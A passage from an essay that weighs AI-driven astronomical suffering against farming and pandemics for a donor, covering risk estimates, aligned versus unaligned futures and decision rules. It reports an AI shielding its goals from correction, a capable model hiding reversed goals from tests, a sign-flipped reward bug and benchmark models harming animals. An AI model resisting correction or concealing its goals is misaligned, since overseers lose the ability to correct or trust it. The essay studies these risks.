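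The donor can keep the two questions apart by multiplying the chance that people lose control of AI by the chance that this leads to astronomical suffering. If the incidents persuade her to raise the first figure from 5% to 10%, the product doubles. But if she had put the second at one in a thousand, she has no reason to change it. (Some routes, such as a war between governments that control their AI, need a separate estimate because nobody loses control.)

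### Published probability estimates

Many people have estimated the probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI. Aird (2020) collected dozens of estimates for different dangers in a public database. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes much higher figures from two people who work on AI risk, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports on a survey of AI researchers. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, built a model of the risk for an essay contest. The estimates vary enormously:

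| Who | What they estimated | Probability | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 | 5% | Median of a survey |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction from uncontrollable AI | 5% | Survey of thousands of researchers |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | About 10% | Product of two judgements |
| James Fodor, 2020 | The same, within 100 years | 0.05% | Estimate for one pathway only |
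| Bates | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI | About 1.6% | Model with uncertain steps |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 50% | Personal judgement in an interview |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2023 | "AI doom" | 70% | Personal judgement |
| Dan Hendrycks, 2023 | "Doom" | Over 80% | Personal judgement |

The highest figure is at least 1,600 times the lowest, partly because the forecasters were answering different questions. An existential catastrophe includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, so people could survive one, and "doom" has no agreed definition. But the judgements also differ greatly, even when the same person makes them. Hendrycks had put his own figure at about 20% two years earlier. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose estimate of about 10% is also in Aird's database, said he would give different numbers if asked again.

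Ord estimated about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that, if they do, they lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. The 50% figure has some support from surveys. According to Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. There is much less evidence for the 20% figure.

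Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But the donor still needs the average, as she did for shrimp. If she assigns a 90% probability to the risk being 1% and a 10% probability to it being 50%, her average is 5.9%.

Agreement between these estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as Aird warns, many of the people in his database had seen one another's figures or discussed the subject together. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and finds no single best way to produce them.

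The main sources describe the probability of s-risks in words, without giving numbers. In *'S-risks'*, 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni agrees that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, but Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability.

The closest thing to a survey is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which covers 67 experts questioned in early 2025. The median respondent gave digital minds a 20% chance of existing by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. If the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for good and bad experiences as a billion people.

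Of the 52 respondents who answered a question on how digital minds would fare after ten years, 20% expected them to have more bad experiences than good. Optimists thought that happy systems might work and sell better, and that digital minds might be able to change whatever made them unhappy. Pessimists pointed to painful training, monotonous work and a lack of legal protection.

That 20% is a share of respondents, not a probability, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds important. The question also asked about the balance of good and bad, and a positive balance can still include a great deal of suffering. If digital minds had the capacity of a billion people and a tenth of that capacity belonged to minds with miserable lives, those minds would suffer as much as 100 million miserable people. That is not far below the number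 of people war and persecution have displaced.

### Are s-risks much less likely than extinction?

80,000 Hours thinks so mainly because people and animals generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, which should give them strong incentives to prevent the worst outcomes. A similar argument about AI is that most goals it could have make no reference to suffering, so very few would lead to deliberate cruelty, although a wide range could lead to extinction. For example, an AI that wanted to cover the planet with factories might kill everyone by taking the land and energy they need, but it would have no reason to keep them alive and in pain.

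This is a strong argument against expecting spite. It is a weaker argument against expecting suffering in worker programs and simulations, because an AI that is indifferent to suffering also has no reason to avoid causing it. In those cases the probability depends more on whether suffering is useful and whether software can feel than on the range of possible goals.

The disagreement is also partly about definitions. 80,000 Hours' low estimate applies to outcomes worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours thinks some future suffering is very likely, and that there could be vastly more of it than has existed on Earth so far, because there may be many more beings. If suffering on that scale were severe, it would count as an s-risk even in a mostly happy future.

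Sotala and Gloor distinguish such an astronomical suffering outcome from a net suffering outcome, in which lives that are mainly suffering outnumber lives that are mainly happy. They discuss an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman for thinking a net suffering outcome less likely. If future civilisations devote some resources to producing as much pleasure as possible and some to producing as much suffering as possible, even a slight general preference for kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering, though the suffering could still be astronomical. A donor who cares only about suffering needs to know the probability of an astronomical suffering outcome, while one who thinks happiness can make up for suffering needs to know the probability of a net suffering outcome.

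Both sides may also be biased. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor suggest that people avoid thinking about horrific possibilities and tend to be too optimistic about the future, which could explain why so few take s-risks seriously. However, 80,000 Hours believes that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks, and most of them probably found the idea plausible to begin with, so their estimates of the risk may be too high.

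Those who think s-risks are reasonably likely can reply that AI could cause one in many separate ways, and that several small probabilities can add up to a substantial one. Suppose we start from Ord's 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI. If that happens, suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI runs very detailed simulations on an astronomical scale, a 30% chance that the simulated beings are sentient if it does, and a 50% chance that they then suffer severely. With these three invented figures, the probability of an s-risk from simulations is 0.45% (10% × 30% × 30% × 50%). If there were four equally likely ways for an s-risk to happen, and no two ever happened together, the total would be 1.8%, nearly a fifth of Ord's 10%.

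But the routes share some assumptions. If software can't feel, neither worker programs nor simulations would produce suffering. If it can, and an AI is indifferent, both may happen in the same future, which should be counted only once. If all four routes always occurred together, the total probability would stay at 0.45%. The result also depends heavily on the invented figures, since halving all three would divide each route's probability by eight.

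## Would a future run by humans contain less suffering than one run by unaligned AI?

An AI powerful enough to fill space with suffering workers could also stop anyone else from doing so. Sotala and Gloor therefore think superintelligence could reduce suffering as well as cause it. Its effect would depend on its goals and on whether people manage to choose them. If human control would lead to far less suffering, the main danger is that people lose control of AI. Otherwise, what people do with an AI that obeys them could be just as dangerous.

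A well-meaning superintelligence could end many kinds of suffering that exist today. It could develop meat made without animals, help governments settle disputes before they fight, and treat diseases in wild animals as well as in people. Sotala and Gloor are more concerned with suffering that may come later. One source is competition. Bostrom imagines an economy of brain emulations, copies of human minds running on computers, in which anxious or unhappy workers are the most productive. A firm that treated its workers better would lose to firms that didn't, so the misery could continue even if everyone disliked it. (The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but only because he thinks happy workers would be more profitable.) Another source is cruelty. Future technology could let people keep prisoners alive to punish them forever, or fill online games with characters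 that feel pain. Players today often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so the victims could greatly outnumber the players.

An AI would probably have to become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, to prevent all of this. A singleton could enforce a ban on painful labour that competing firms would otherwise evade. But nobody could correct it, so a mistake in its goals could last for a very long time. DiGiovanni explains that an AI has reason to protect its goals from change, because it judges every plan, including a plan to change its goals, by its current goals.

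### Why human control might be safer

People care about suffering at least a little, and an unaligned AI might not care at all. Suppose an AI can build workers that suffer or workers that don't, but the ones that don't suffer use 0.1% more energy. An AI that gives suffering no weight will build the ones that suffer, whether it needs a thousand workers or 10^20. People who knew about the suffering would probably accept the extra energy use to prevent it, and an AI aligned with them would do the same. An aligned AI could also run fewer simulations, or make them too crude to contain anyone who can feel.

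Sotala and Gloor cite an argument by Ben West that people who cause suffering are usually lazy, not evil. If growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising chickens, factory farming might end without anyone becoming kinder, much as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. But West accepts that efficiency could also increase suffering, for example if the easiest way to make a convincing game character is to make one that can suffer.

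There is also some evidence that people improve. DiGiovanni points to a long-term trend of people extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, and to rising health and life satisfaction. If people stay in control, they may have time to notice their moral mistakes, while an unaligned AI would have no reason to look for any.

### Why it might not be

Factory farming exists even though people care about suffering and could spare hens much of their pain by paying more for eggs. This makes it less certain that people would pay even 0.1% to spare a digital worker, whose distress would be even harder to notice.

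In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that nearly all past societies committed atrocities, often without seeing anything wrong with them. It would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He thinks the future will lose more value, in expectation, from moral errors than from extinction. However, he also counts the failure to create happy lives as a loss, so his claim doesn't imply that a human future would contain more suffering than one run by AI.

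He worries more about wild animals than farmed ones. Most people would abolish factory farms if it were easy, but they like wild nature and want to keep it, and some may want to take it to other planets. DiGiovanni notes that people who value undisturbed nature would not accept digital minds as a substitute, so they would have a reason to spread real animals even if software did all the useful work. An unaligned AI would be unlikely to care about forests, so human control may make wild animal suffering on other planets more likely.

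People might also create far more minds than an unaligned AI, which would create them only when they served its other goals. People might want workers, companions and game characters, and some would create happy minds because they think happy lives are good. Suppose an unaligned AI creates 10^20 minds, of which 10% suffer severely, and a human civilisation creates 10^22, of which 0.1% do. Both futures contain 10^19 severely suffering minds, even though the humans treat the average mind much better. Most people would still prefer the human future in this example because it could contain far more happiness, but a donor who counts only suffering would have no preference.

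Alignment by itself doesn't require concern for anyone except the people giving the instructions. If a chicken company asks an aligned AI to fit more birds into a shed, the AI may help it do so effectively. A wise AI could advise against it, but Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would listen, since most people who come to believe they shouldn't eat meat keep eating it.

Human control could also mean rule by one cruel person. Past tyrants needed soldiers and officials who could refuse orders or turn against them, but a ruler with an aligned superintelligence might not need anyone's help. Sharing power widely would not remove the danger. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that gives everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what they do there. If one in a million of 8 billion owners used theirs to torture digital minds, there would be 8,000 such places.

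People have often corrected their moral mistakes, but AI could make that harder by preserving the values of whoever built it. Distance could also make it harder. DiGiovanni warns that if people settle space before thinking carefully about ethics, their civilisations may be too far apart to agree on how to reduce suffering. If people on Earth later decided that digital minds deserved protection, most of those minds might live under governments that had never reconsidered the question.

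### Near misses

An AI could also cause terrible suffering because its makers almost succeeded in aligning it. Few arbitrary goals would lead an AI to hurt anyone deliberately, but an AI that protects others from suffering must recognise suffering and treat it as very important. A small error could make the AI use the same abilities to produce suffering.

The simplest error of this kind is a reversed sign. Suppose V is a score for how good the world is by human standards, and developers build an AI to make V as high as possible. If a mistake turns V into -V, the AI will try to make the world as bad as possible by those standards. The same mistake would do much less harm in an AI with an arbitrary goal. For example, an AI meant to build as many factories as possible would demolish them instead.

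Something similar has already happened on a small scale. DiGiovanni describes an error that Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019, when they were training a language model at OpenAI to write text that people liked. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the text that people rated worst. The bug also reversed a penalty that would otherwise have made the output degenerate into nonsense, so the model wrote fluent English. Raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished. They could fix the bug and start again, which might be impossible with a superintelligent AI.

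Other near misses involve a mistaken idea of what people value. An AI trying to create as many happy minds as possible might identify happiness by what minds say about themselves, and so create trillions that report being happy while they suffer. An AI could also learn the wrong values from human behaviour. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they feared the drugs would cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such attitudes might allow enormous suffering for the sake of something few people today care about.

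But most small errors in alignment would probably be no worse than ordinary alignment failure. Some would not increase suffering, for example if the AI filled space with minds that felt nothing. Others might produce minds that were sometimes in pain, like the workers of an indifferent AI. Developers would also have a good chance of noticing a reversed sign that made a model do the opposite of what they wanted, because it would behave very badly in tests. They could miss the error if the model was capable enough to hide its goals.

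Whether near misses make alignment research harmful depends on how likely and how bad the worst ones are. Suppose an ordinary unaligned AI would cause 1 unit of suffering and a properly aligned one 0.2, and that more research lowers the chance of ordinary failure by 11 percentage points while raising the chance of success by 10 and of a near miss by 1. If near misses are as bad as ordinary failure, the research reduces expected suffering by 0.08 units. If one near miss in a hundred is instead a disaster, such as a reversed sign in the AI's goal, and the rest are still as bad as ordinary failure, that disaster would have to cause about 800 units of suffering to cancel the benefit.

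These figures are invented, but a ratio of 800 isn't absurd. An indifferent AI would create suffering only where it was useful, while an AI whose goal had been reversed might devote all its resources to causing it. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment research is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, because such research could also help a cruel ruler or an AI that spreads sentient life without preventing its suffering. He still expects successful alignment to reduce other risks, such as suffering among an AI's workers and wars between AIs, and to give people time to decide how to settle space.

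Developers may be able to keep much of the benefit while avoiding the worst errors. Sotala and Gloor discuss AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human values. If the AI has no description of the outcomes people consider worse than death, reversing its goal won't make it pursue them. Sotala and Gloor also suggest giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious goal to fall back on if its main goal fails a safety check. With the fallback goal, the AI might not be able to build an ideal world, but it could prevent disasters while people worked out what they wanted.

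### Four possible futures

The word "aligned" covers futures with very different victims:

| Who or what the AI serves | Main victims | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Its own goals (unaligned AI) | Digital workers and simulated minds, and people and animals caught in a takeover or a war between AIs | Whether software can suffer, whether suffering is useful to the AI, and whether it has rivals |
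| Typical human values | Farmed and wild animals, digital workers and game characters | How many minds people create, what it costs to spare them, and whether people can still correct mistakes |
| A malevolent ruler | Enemies, hated groups and digital minds created for punishment | What the ruler wants, whether anyone can remove him, and whether his rule outlasts him |
| All sentient beings | Beings whose suffering the AI fails to recognise, and possibly all of them after a near miss | How well the AI detects and weighs suffering, and how accurately developers specify its goal |

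If software can suffer, an AI with typical human values would probably cause less suffering than an unaligned one. Even weak concern about suffering would rule out some of the painful methods an indifferent AI would use. That advantage could disappear if people created many more minds or spread wildlife across the galaxy. A malevolent ruler could easily be worse than an indifferent AI because he would cause suffering on purpose, although he might choose fewer victims.

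If software can't suffer, an unaligned AI that killed all people and animals would leave nobody on Earth to suffer, while humans might keep farming animals for centuries and take them to other planets. A donor who counted only suffering might conclude that the unaligned AI had done less harm. Few people would accept this conclusion, or the similar one about nuclear war. Still, avoiding extinction and reducing suffering are different goals, and alignment research may do more for one than the other.

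### Including non-humans in an AI's values

One way to protect animals and digital minds is to give an AI values that directly include their interests. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* starts from Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody knows how to build the AI that Yudkowsky proposed, which would model each person's mind in detail, work out what that person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had much longer to think, and act on the wishes that the models shared.

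Yudkowsky's version of coherent extrapolated volition includes only people alive now. Moret proposes a sentientist version that also models the wishes of animals and digital minds. He compares leaving out these groups to building an AI that follows only the considered wishes of the chief executive of the company that made it. The executive might come to care about everyone after enough thought, but other people would be foolish to rely on that. Animals have even less reason to rely on humans coming to care about them, given how people treat them now.

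Moret also thinks non-humans are easier to hurt on an astronomical scale, partly because digital minds are easy to copy. Wild animals can also go on suffering for generations without anyone keeping it going, whereas people in misery try to escape, fight back or stop having children. It is also harder to tell whether an unfamiliar animal or program is suffering, so someone might hurt it without knowing.

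If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could cheat by creating vast numbers of digital minds that were very easy to please. Moret would therefore have it consult only the beings that exist at the time of each decision, and add new ones as soon as they appear. If people filled a planet with wild animals, those animals' wish not to suffer would count from then on, and Moret expects the AI to relieve their suffering.

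Yudkowsky has objected that animals' wishes, such as a predator's wish to hunt, may differ so much from ours that we would dislike the result. Moret replies that the prey's wishes would also count and that no wish is stronger than the wish to escape extreme pain. That is a good answer about predators, but Moret admits that we have no idea what even a squirrel would want if it were far more intelligent. There are over a billion wild insects and mites for every person, so if each counted as much as a person, the AI's decisions could depend mostly on what insects and mites would want if they were that intelligent.

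Yudkowsky also objects that most people never agreed to share control with animals, so the developers would be forcing their own opinions on everyone else. If people would care about animals after enough thought, the human-only version would protect them anyway. Moret answers that animals have a claim too because the AI will affect them, and that Yudkowsky would include children and people who have never heard of AI. Neither reply settles what developers should do if most of the public opposes including animals.

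The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that following the wishes of greatly improved minds would amount to replacing humanity with them, a worry that applies to both versions. Moret points out that the AI would improve only its models of people and animals and leave the originals unchanged, unless the models wanted otherwise.

Near misses are a more serious difficulty, and Moret accepts that they count against his proposal. An AI that values digital minds may create many of them, and if it is bad at recognising their pain, it may cause more suffering than an AI that never cared about them. An error that reversed the AI's goal would also be worse under his proposal than under the human-only version, because the AI would then work against the wishes of every sentient being. Moret adds that people who prefer the human-only version might react so strongly against the sentientist one that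 animals would end up worse off. He therefore recommends his version only if developers can implement it successfully, and leaves open whether they should try.

### How language models treat animals now

Today's language models may give some idea of whether AI would learn concern for animals from people without special effort. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked 17 models about statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. On average, the models recognised the discrimination 86% of the time, but even the model most likely to condemn the statements called them morally wrong only about 53% of the time. Many people would not condemn the statements either, so the models may just reflect common opinion.

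A model might also sound concerned just because it has read a lot about animal welfare. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses a test called ANIMA, which is meant to separate familiarity with the subject from opinion. Each item pairs an answer in the animals' favor with one that acknowledges their welfare but reaches a different conclusion. The two answers share most of their vocabulary, so knowing the right words shouldn't help.

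Models' actions may matter more than what they write about ethics. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book trips for customers who didn't mention animals. For a customer who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, for example, a model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so 19% of the time.

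The researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so a low score partly shows that the models gave customers what they seemed to want, but an aligned AI might do the same. When the instructions said that the agent worked for a travel company that cared about people, animals and places, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could take animals into account, but they usually didn't unless their instructions prompted them to.

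The models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they tended to avoid activities whose effects on animals had received more public attention. This is weak evidence because there were so few scenarios, but it fits the idea that models learn concern that people have already expressed. If so, that learned concern would do little to protect digital minds whose suffering nobody had noticed.

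*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested whether models would use extra fuel to spare an animal. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel. The tractors had plenty of fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. The instructions said that the models' scores would partly depend on acting morally, but didn't explain what that meant. GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4% of the animals and was also the best harvester, while GPT-4o mini killed 98.8%. All nine models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they were able to steer around obstacles.

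Without the line about morality, all six models in the comparison killed more than 84% of the animals. Even with that line, all nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, perhaps to protect the farmer's property. The models may have treated the harvest as a game in which no real animal could be hurt, although their instructions were to act as though it were real. Both experiments come from a group that works to make AI more compassionate, so independent researchers should repeat them.

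The effect of the moral instruction was also easy to weaken. Adding four short points about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 killed from 3% to 18%, and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash killed from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. If future AI systems behave the same way, their treatment of animals could depend on details of their instructions that the writers never thought were related to animals.

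## How can a certain harm be weighed against an uncertain catastrophe?

To compare AI with farming and war by expected suffering, the donor has to put guesses about AI into the same formula as counts of hens and refugees. She may also doubt that she should base her decision on a tiny probability of an enormous harm.

### How bad would the catastrophe have to be?

Gloor imagines that in 10% of possible futures, life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it does now. In another 10%, a civilisation spreads through space and creates astronomical numbers of suffering minds, with little or no happiness. Gloor concludes that, if both kinds of future last equally long, making the catastrophic kind even one percentage point less likely would reduce suffering far more than turning every ordinary future into a paradise.

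To see what this conclusion requires, let an ordinary future contain 1 unit of suffering and a catastrophic one S units. A project that ends a share f of the suffering in ordinary futures averts, on average,

0.1 × f

A project that cuts the probability of catastrophe by d, so that those futures turn out ordinary instead, averts

d × (S − 1)

The two projects are equally good when

S = 1 + 0.1 × f / d

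If the first project ends all of today's suffering (f = 1), S has to be 11 when d is one percentage point and 100,001 when d is one in a million. These inputs are illustrative. Gloor thinks that today's conditions are unlikely to last indefinitely and that futures as bad as his catastrophic one are very rare.

No donor can end all of today's suffering, but the result depends only on the ratio of f to d. If her money could either end a millionth of today's suffering or cut the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion, the break-even point would be 101.

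If the victims are digital minds, the donor must also multiply S by p, the probability that such minds can suffer. The AI project then averts d × (p × S − 1), and the break-even value of S is the previous value divided by p. The table again sets f at 1 and uses the two invented probabilities from the earlier discussion of digital minds, 2.5% and 0.02%.

| Cut in the probability of catastrophe | Minds certainly sentient | 2.5% chance | 0.02% chance |
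|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 11 | 440 | 55,000 |
| One in a million | 100,001 | About 4 million | About 500 million |

(If software can't feel, the AI project does harm in this example, because it replaces a future where nobody suffers with one like today's.)

S could plausibly exceed most of these figures. If every wild insect and mite had the median welfare range of a shrimp, all 10^19 of them together would have as much capacity for suffering as about 3 × 10^17 people. A single star supporting 10^25 miserable minds with human welfare ranges would have about 30 million times that capacity. Sixteen such stars would be enough to reach even the largest figure in the table.

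S also depends on how long the catastrophe lasts. A miserable civilisation that collapsed after a century would cause far less suffering than one that lasted a billion years. Rethink Priorities similarly found that preventing extinction has astronomical value only under a few assumptions about how risk and population change over time.

The value of d is harder to defend. It depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the main sources describe only in words, and on how much of that probability a project removes, for which there is no track record. It could also be negative. If the donor sees a 51% chance that a project lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million and a 49% chance that it raises it by the same amount, her average d is only two in a hundred million, and the break-even point rises from 100,001 to about 5 million. If she swaps the two percentages, her average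 d is negative and no value of S above 1 makes the project worthwhile.

The value of f may also be too high. DiGiovanni describes an argument that if no s-risk occurs, future people will probably eliminate severe suffering without our help. Suppose they do so within a century and the future lasts a million years. Ending today's suffering now would then avert only a ten-thousandth of what Gloor's example assumes, and the break-even point for a one-in-a-million cut would fall from 100,001 to about 10. The argument is much less convincing for animals than for people, because the number of farmed animals is still rising.

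### Farming and engineered pandemics

A comparison is easier when the catastrophe has a limited number of victims. One writer has estimated that farmed animal suffering is at least 100 times larger in scale than the expected deaths from engineered pandemics.

The calculation starts from Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction this century. Spread evenly over 80 years, that is about 1 in 2,360 a year. With 9 billion people alive, the expected toll is about 3.8 million deaths a year. For farming, the calculation uses the 83 billion land animals and 128 billion farmed fish killed in 2022. Multiplying these by deliberately low welfare ranges, 0.1 for the land animals and 0.01 for the fish, gives the equivalent of about 9.6 billion people.

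The arithmetic is correct, and the actual ratio is about 2,500, so a factor of 100 seems cautious. But the calculation compares human deaths with animals killed as if they measured the same thing. It counts a broiler as a tenth of a person, although the broiler lives for six weeks and a pandemic might shorten a person's life by forty years. The writer acknowledges that the calculation omits lifespan.

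If suffering is all that matters, correcting this makes farming look even worse by comparison. Suppose each pandemic victim spends two weeks in disabling pain for 16 waking hours a day. At a weight of 10 per hour, 3.8 million deaths would involve about 8.5 billion weighted hours of pain. Chicken farming alone causes 46 trillion a year by the earlier estimate, over 5,000 times as much.

If lost years of life matter too, the factor of 100 is less certain. At forty years lost per death, the expected loss from pandemics is about 152 million years of life annually. At the writer's low welfare ranges, the chickens, pigs, cattle and fish alive on farms at any time have the same total capacity for welfare as about 4.9 billion people. If a year on a farm is as bad for an animal, relative to its welfare range, as losing a year of life is for a person, farming is only 32 times worse than pandemics.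 With Rethink Priorities' median ranges, the ratio is between 140 and 190 for chickens, pigs and fish alone.

Counting future generations could nearly erase the difference. One reader of the estimate supposed that each future life matters a thousandth as much as a present one, but that a million times as many people will live in the future as are alive now. Extinction would then be about a thousand times worse, and the original ratio of 2,500 would fall to 2.5. A donor who cares only about suffering wouldn't make this adjustment, since people who never exist don't suffer.

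Even if the probability of extinction were 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 30, the original ratio would still be about 210, because a pandemic can't kill more people than there are. A catastrophe involving digital minds has no such limit, so the donor can always offset a smaller probability by imagining more victims. The pandemic estimate also leaves out pandemics that kill many people without causing extinction. Its writer points out that a smaller problem may still be easier to solve.

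### Should a tiny probability decide the choice?

Rethink Priorities' CURVE series, on causes and uncertainty, gives an extreme example of how expected value reasoning can go wrong. A stranger claims to have magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. However unlikely you think his claim is, he can promise a reward large enough to give handing over the wallet the higher expected value. A donor who always follows expected suffering is in a similar position, because whenever she lowers her estimate of d, someone can suggest that S might be larger.

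She could decide to ignore any chance below, say, 1 in 100,000. In Gloor's example, a project that cuts the probability of catastrophe by one in a million would then count for nothing, and ending today's suffering would be better whatever the value of S. The rule gives this result only if she applies it to her own chance of making a difference, because the catastrophe itself has a probability of 10%. If 100,000 donors could each cut that probability by one in a million, together they could remove the whole 10%, yet under this rule each of them would ignore the project. The threshold is also arbitrary.

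Another possibility is risk aversion, which can mean several things. Rethink Priorities discusses aversion to bad outcomes, to making no difference, and to poorly known probabilities. These kinds of aversion can lead to opposite choices.

Someone averse to bad outcomes gives them more weight than their probability. One way to do this, based on a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, is to square the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Squaring the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 0.81, so the donor treats the catastrophe as if its probability were 19%. If the remaining 80% of futures contain no suffering, ordinary futures get a weight of 17% (0.81 − 0.64). The break-even point for a cut of one percentage point then moves from 11 to about 10.4, slightly in favour of the AI project. The shift is small because squaring also gives more weight to the suffering in ordinary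 futures.

Someone averse to making no difference applies the same caution to the effect of her own money. Ending today's suffering helps only if the future turns out to be ordinary, so it has a 10% chance of making a difference, which she squares to get 1%. The AI project's one-in-a-million chance becomes one in a trillion, so the project is better only if S exceeds about 10 billion. This attitude also favours helping people over shrimp, because shrimp may feel nothing. Aversion to bad outcomes instead favours helping shrimp, because it would be terrible if trillions of them were suffering.

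It is hard to justify giving this much weight to a donor's wish to have an effect. A suffering mind is no better off because the person who might have helped it chose a cause where success was more likely. Still, many people probably do give the wish that much weight, which may explain why a campaign against cages, with results they can count, seems more attractive than AI research even to people who accept the larger figures.

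Aversion to poorly known probabilities is easier to defend, at least as a precaution. If the donor estimates d at one in a million but thinks the true value could plausibly be a hundred times lower, she might use the lower figure. The break-even point then rises to about 10 million. To be consistent, she should also use a low figure for farming. At the bottom of the published range for chickens, most of the expected benefit of helping hens disappears.

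The donor could also keep expected value but distrust extreme estimates. Suppose that before looking at any project, she expects it to avert zero units of suffering, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then reads that an AI project would avert 1,000 units, based on a d of one in a million and an S of about a billion. She thinks the estimate could easily be wrong by its own size. If both her starting belief and the error follow normal distributions, the weight she should give the estimate is

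0.1² / (0.1² + 1,000²)

or about one in a hundred million. After taking the estimate into account, she should expect the project to avert only 0.00001 units. An estimate of 1 unit would have left her expecting 0.01, and an estimate of 0.1 units would have left her expecting 0.05. Beyond a certain size, a bigger claim persuades her less, so no value of S makes the AI project better than ending today's suffering, which averts 0.1.

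Researchers at Rethink Priorities apply a similar idea to time. They estimated how uncertainty grows as forecasts extend further into the future, and they show why someone reasoning this way may give estimates less weight the further ahead they extend.

| Rule | Break-even S for a cut of one percentage point | Break-even S for a cut of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering | 11 | 100,001 |
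| Ignore chances of making a difference below 1 in 100,000 | 11 | None |
| Square the chance of doing at least as well | 10.4 | About 94,000 |
| Square the chance of making a difference | 101 | About 10 billion |
| Use a d a hundred times lower | 1,001 | About 10 million |
| Sceptical starting belief | None | None |

Distrusting extreme estimates seems the most reasonable of these alternatives, because it responds to the evidence without changing what the donor cares about. But the result depends on her starting belief about how much good projects do. If that belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, she has practically ruled out any project that averts 1,000 units before looking at one. She would discount large estimates much less if she started from a heavy-tailed distribution, like the one for the sizes of wars. To defend her starting belief, she would need evidence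 about how often huge claims turn out to be true, and there is little of it for claims about the distant future.

### Cluelessness

The donor can use these rules to compare the projects only if she can estimate their effects. She may be unable to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Research on AI safety might prevent a disaster, or it might reassure companies and encourage them to move faster. A campaign against cages might make people more concerned about digital minds, or it might provoke a backlash that makes them less concerned.

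One of DiGiovanni's two replies in his guide to s-risks is that the donor may not need to predict the distant future if the world will soon enter a lasting state, or lock-in. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that something will undo the effect of her project. The chance that the effect lasts a thousand years is then about 0.004%. But if a lock-in happens in 20 years, perhaps because a powerful AI protects its goals from change, the effect only has to last until then, and the chance of that is about 82%. She still has to know which lasting state would contain less suffering, and DiGiovanni accepts that this could be very difficult. Comparing a human future with one run by unaligned AI, for example, requires many assumptions.

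The other reply is that people today could put later generations in a better position to prevent s-risks, since those generations will know more about the dangers. DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. This approach requires less detailed predictions, but the knowledge and resources passed on can also help people who cause suffering. It also works only if later generations have time to act, which they may not if lock-in happens within 20 years.

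In a series of essays, DiGiovanni has since developed a much stronger version of the problem, based on what he calls unawareness. We can imagine some possible futures only in outline, such as "misaligned AIs take over", and there are others we haven't thought of at all. We can't calculate the odds as we would for a six-sided die, because we don't have a complete list of what might happen after superintelligence. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) therefore gives each action a range of expected values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the gaps. We can prefer one action to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

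For example, let S be a billion and suppose reasonable estimates of d run from minus one in a million to plus one in a million. The AI project might then avert 1,000 units of suffering or add 1,000. Ending today's suffering averts 0.1 units directly, but its indirect effects on the distant future might range from averting 500 units to adding 500. Neither project is better under every estimate. The projects aren't tied, because doubling the direct benefit to 0.2 would break a tie, and here it still leaves neither project better under every estimate.

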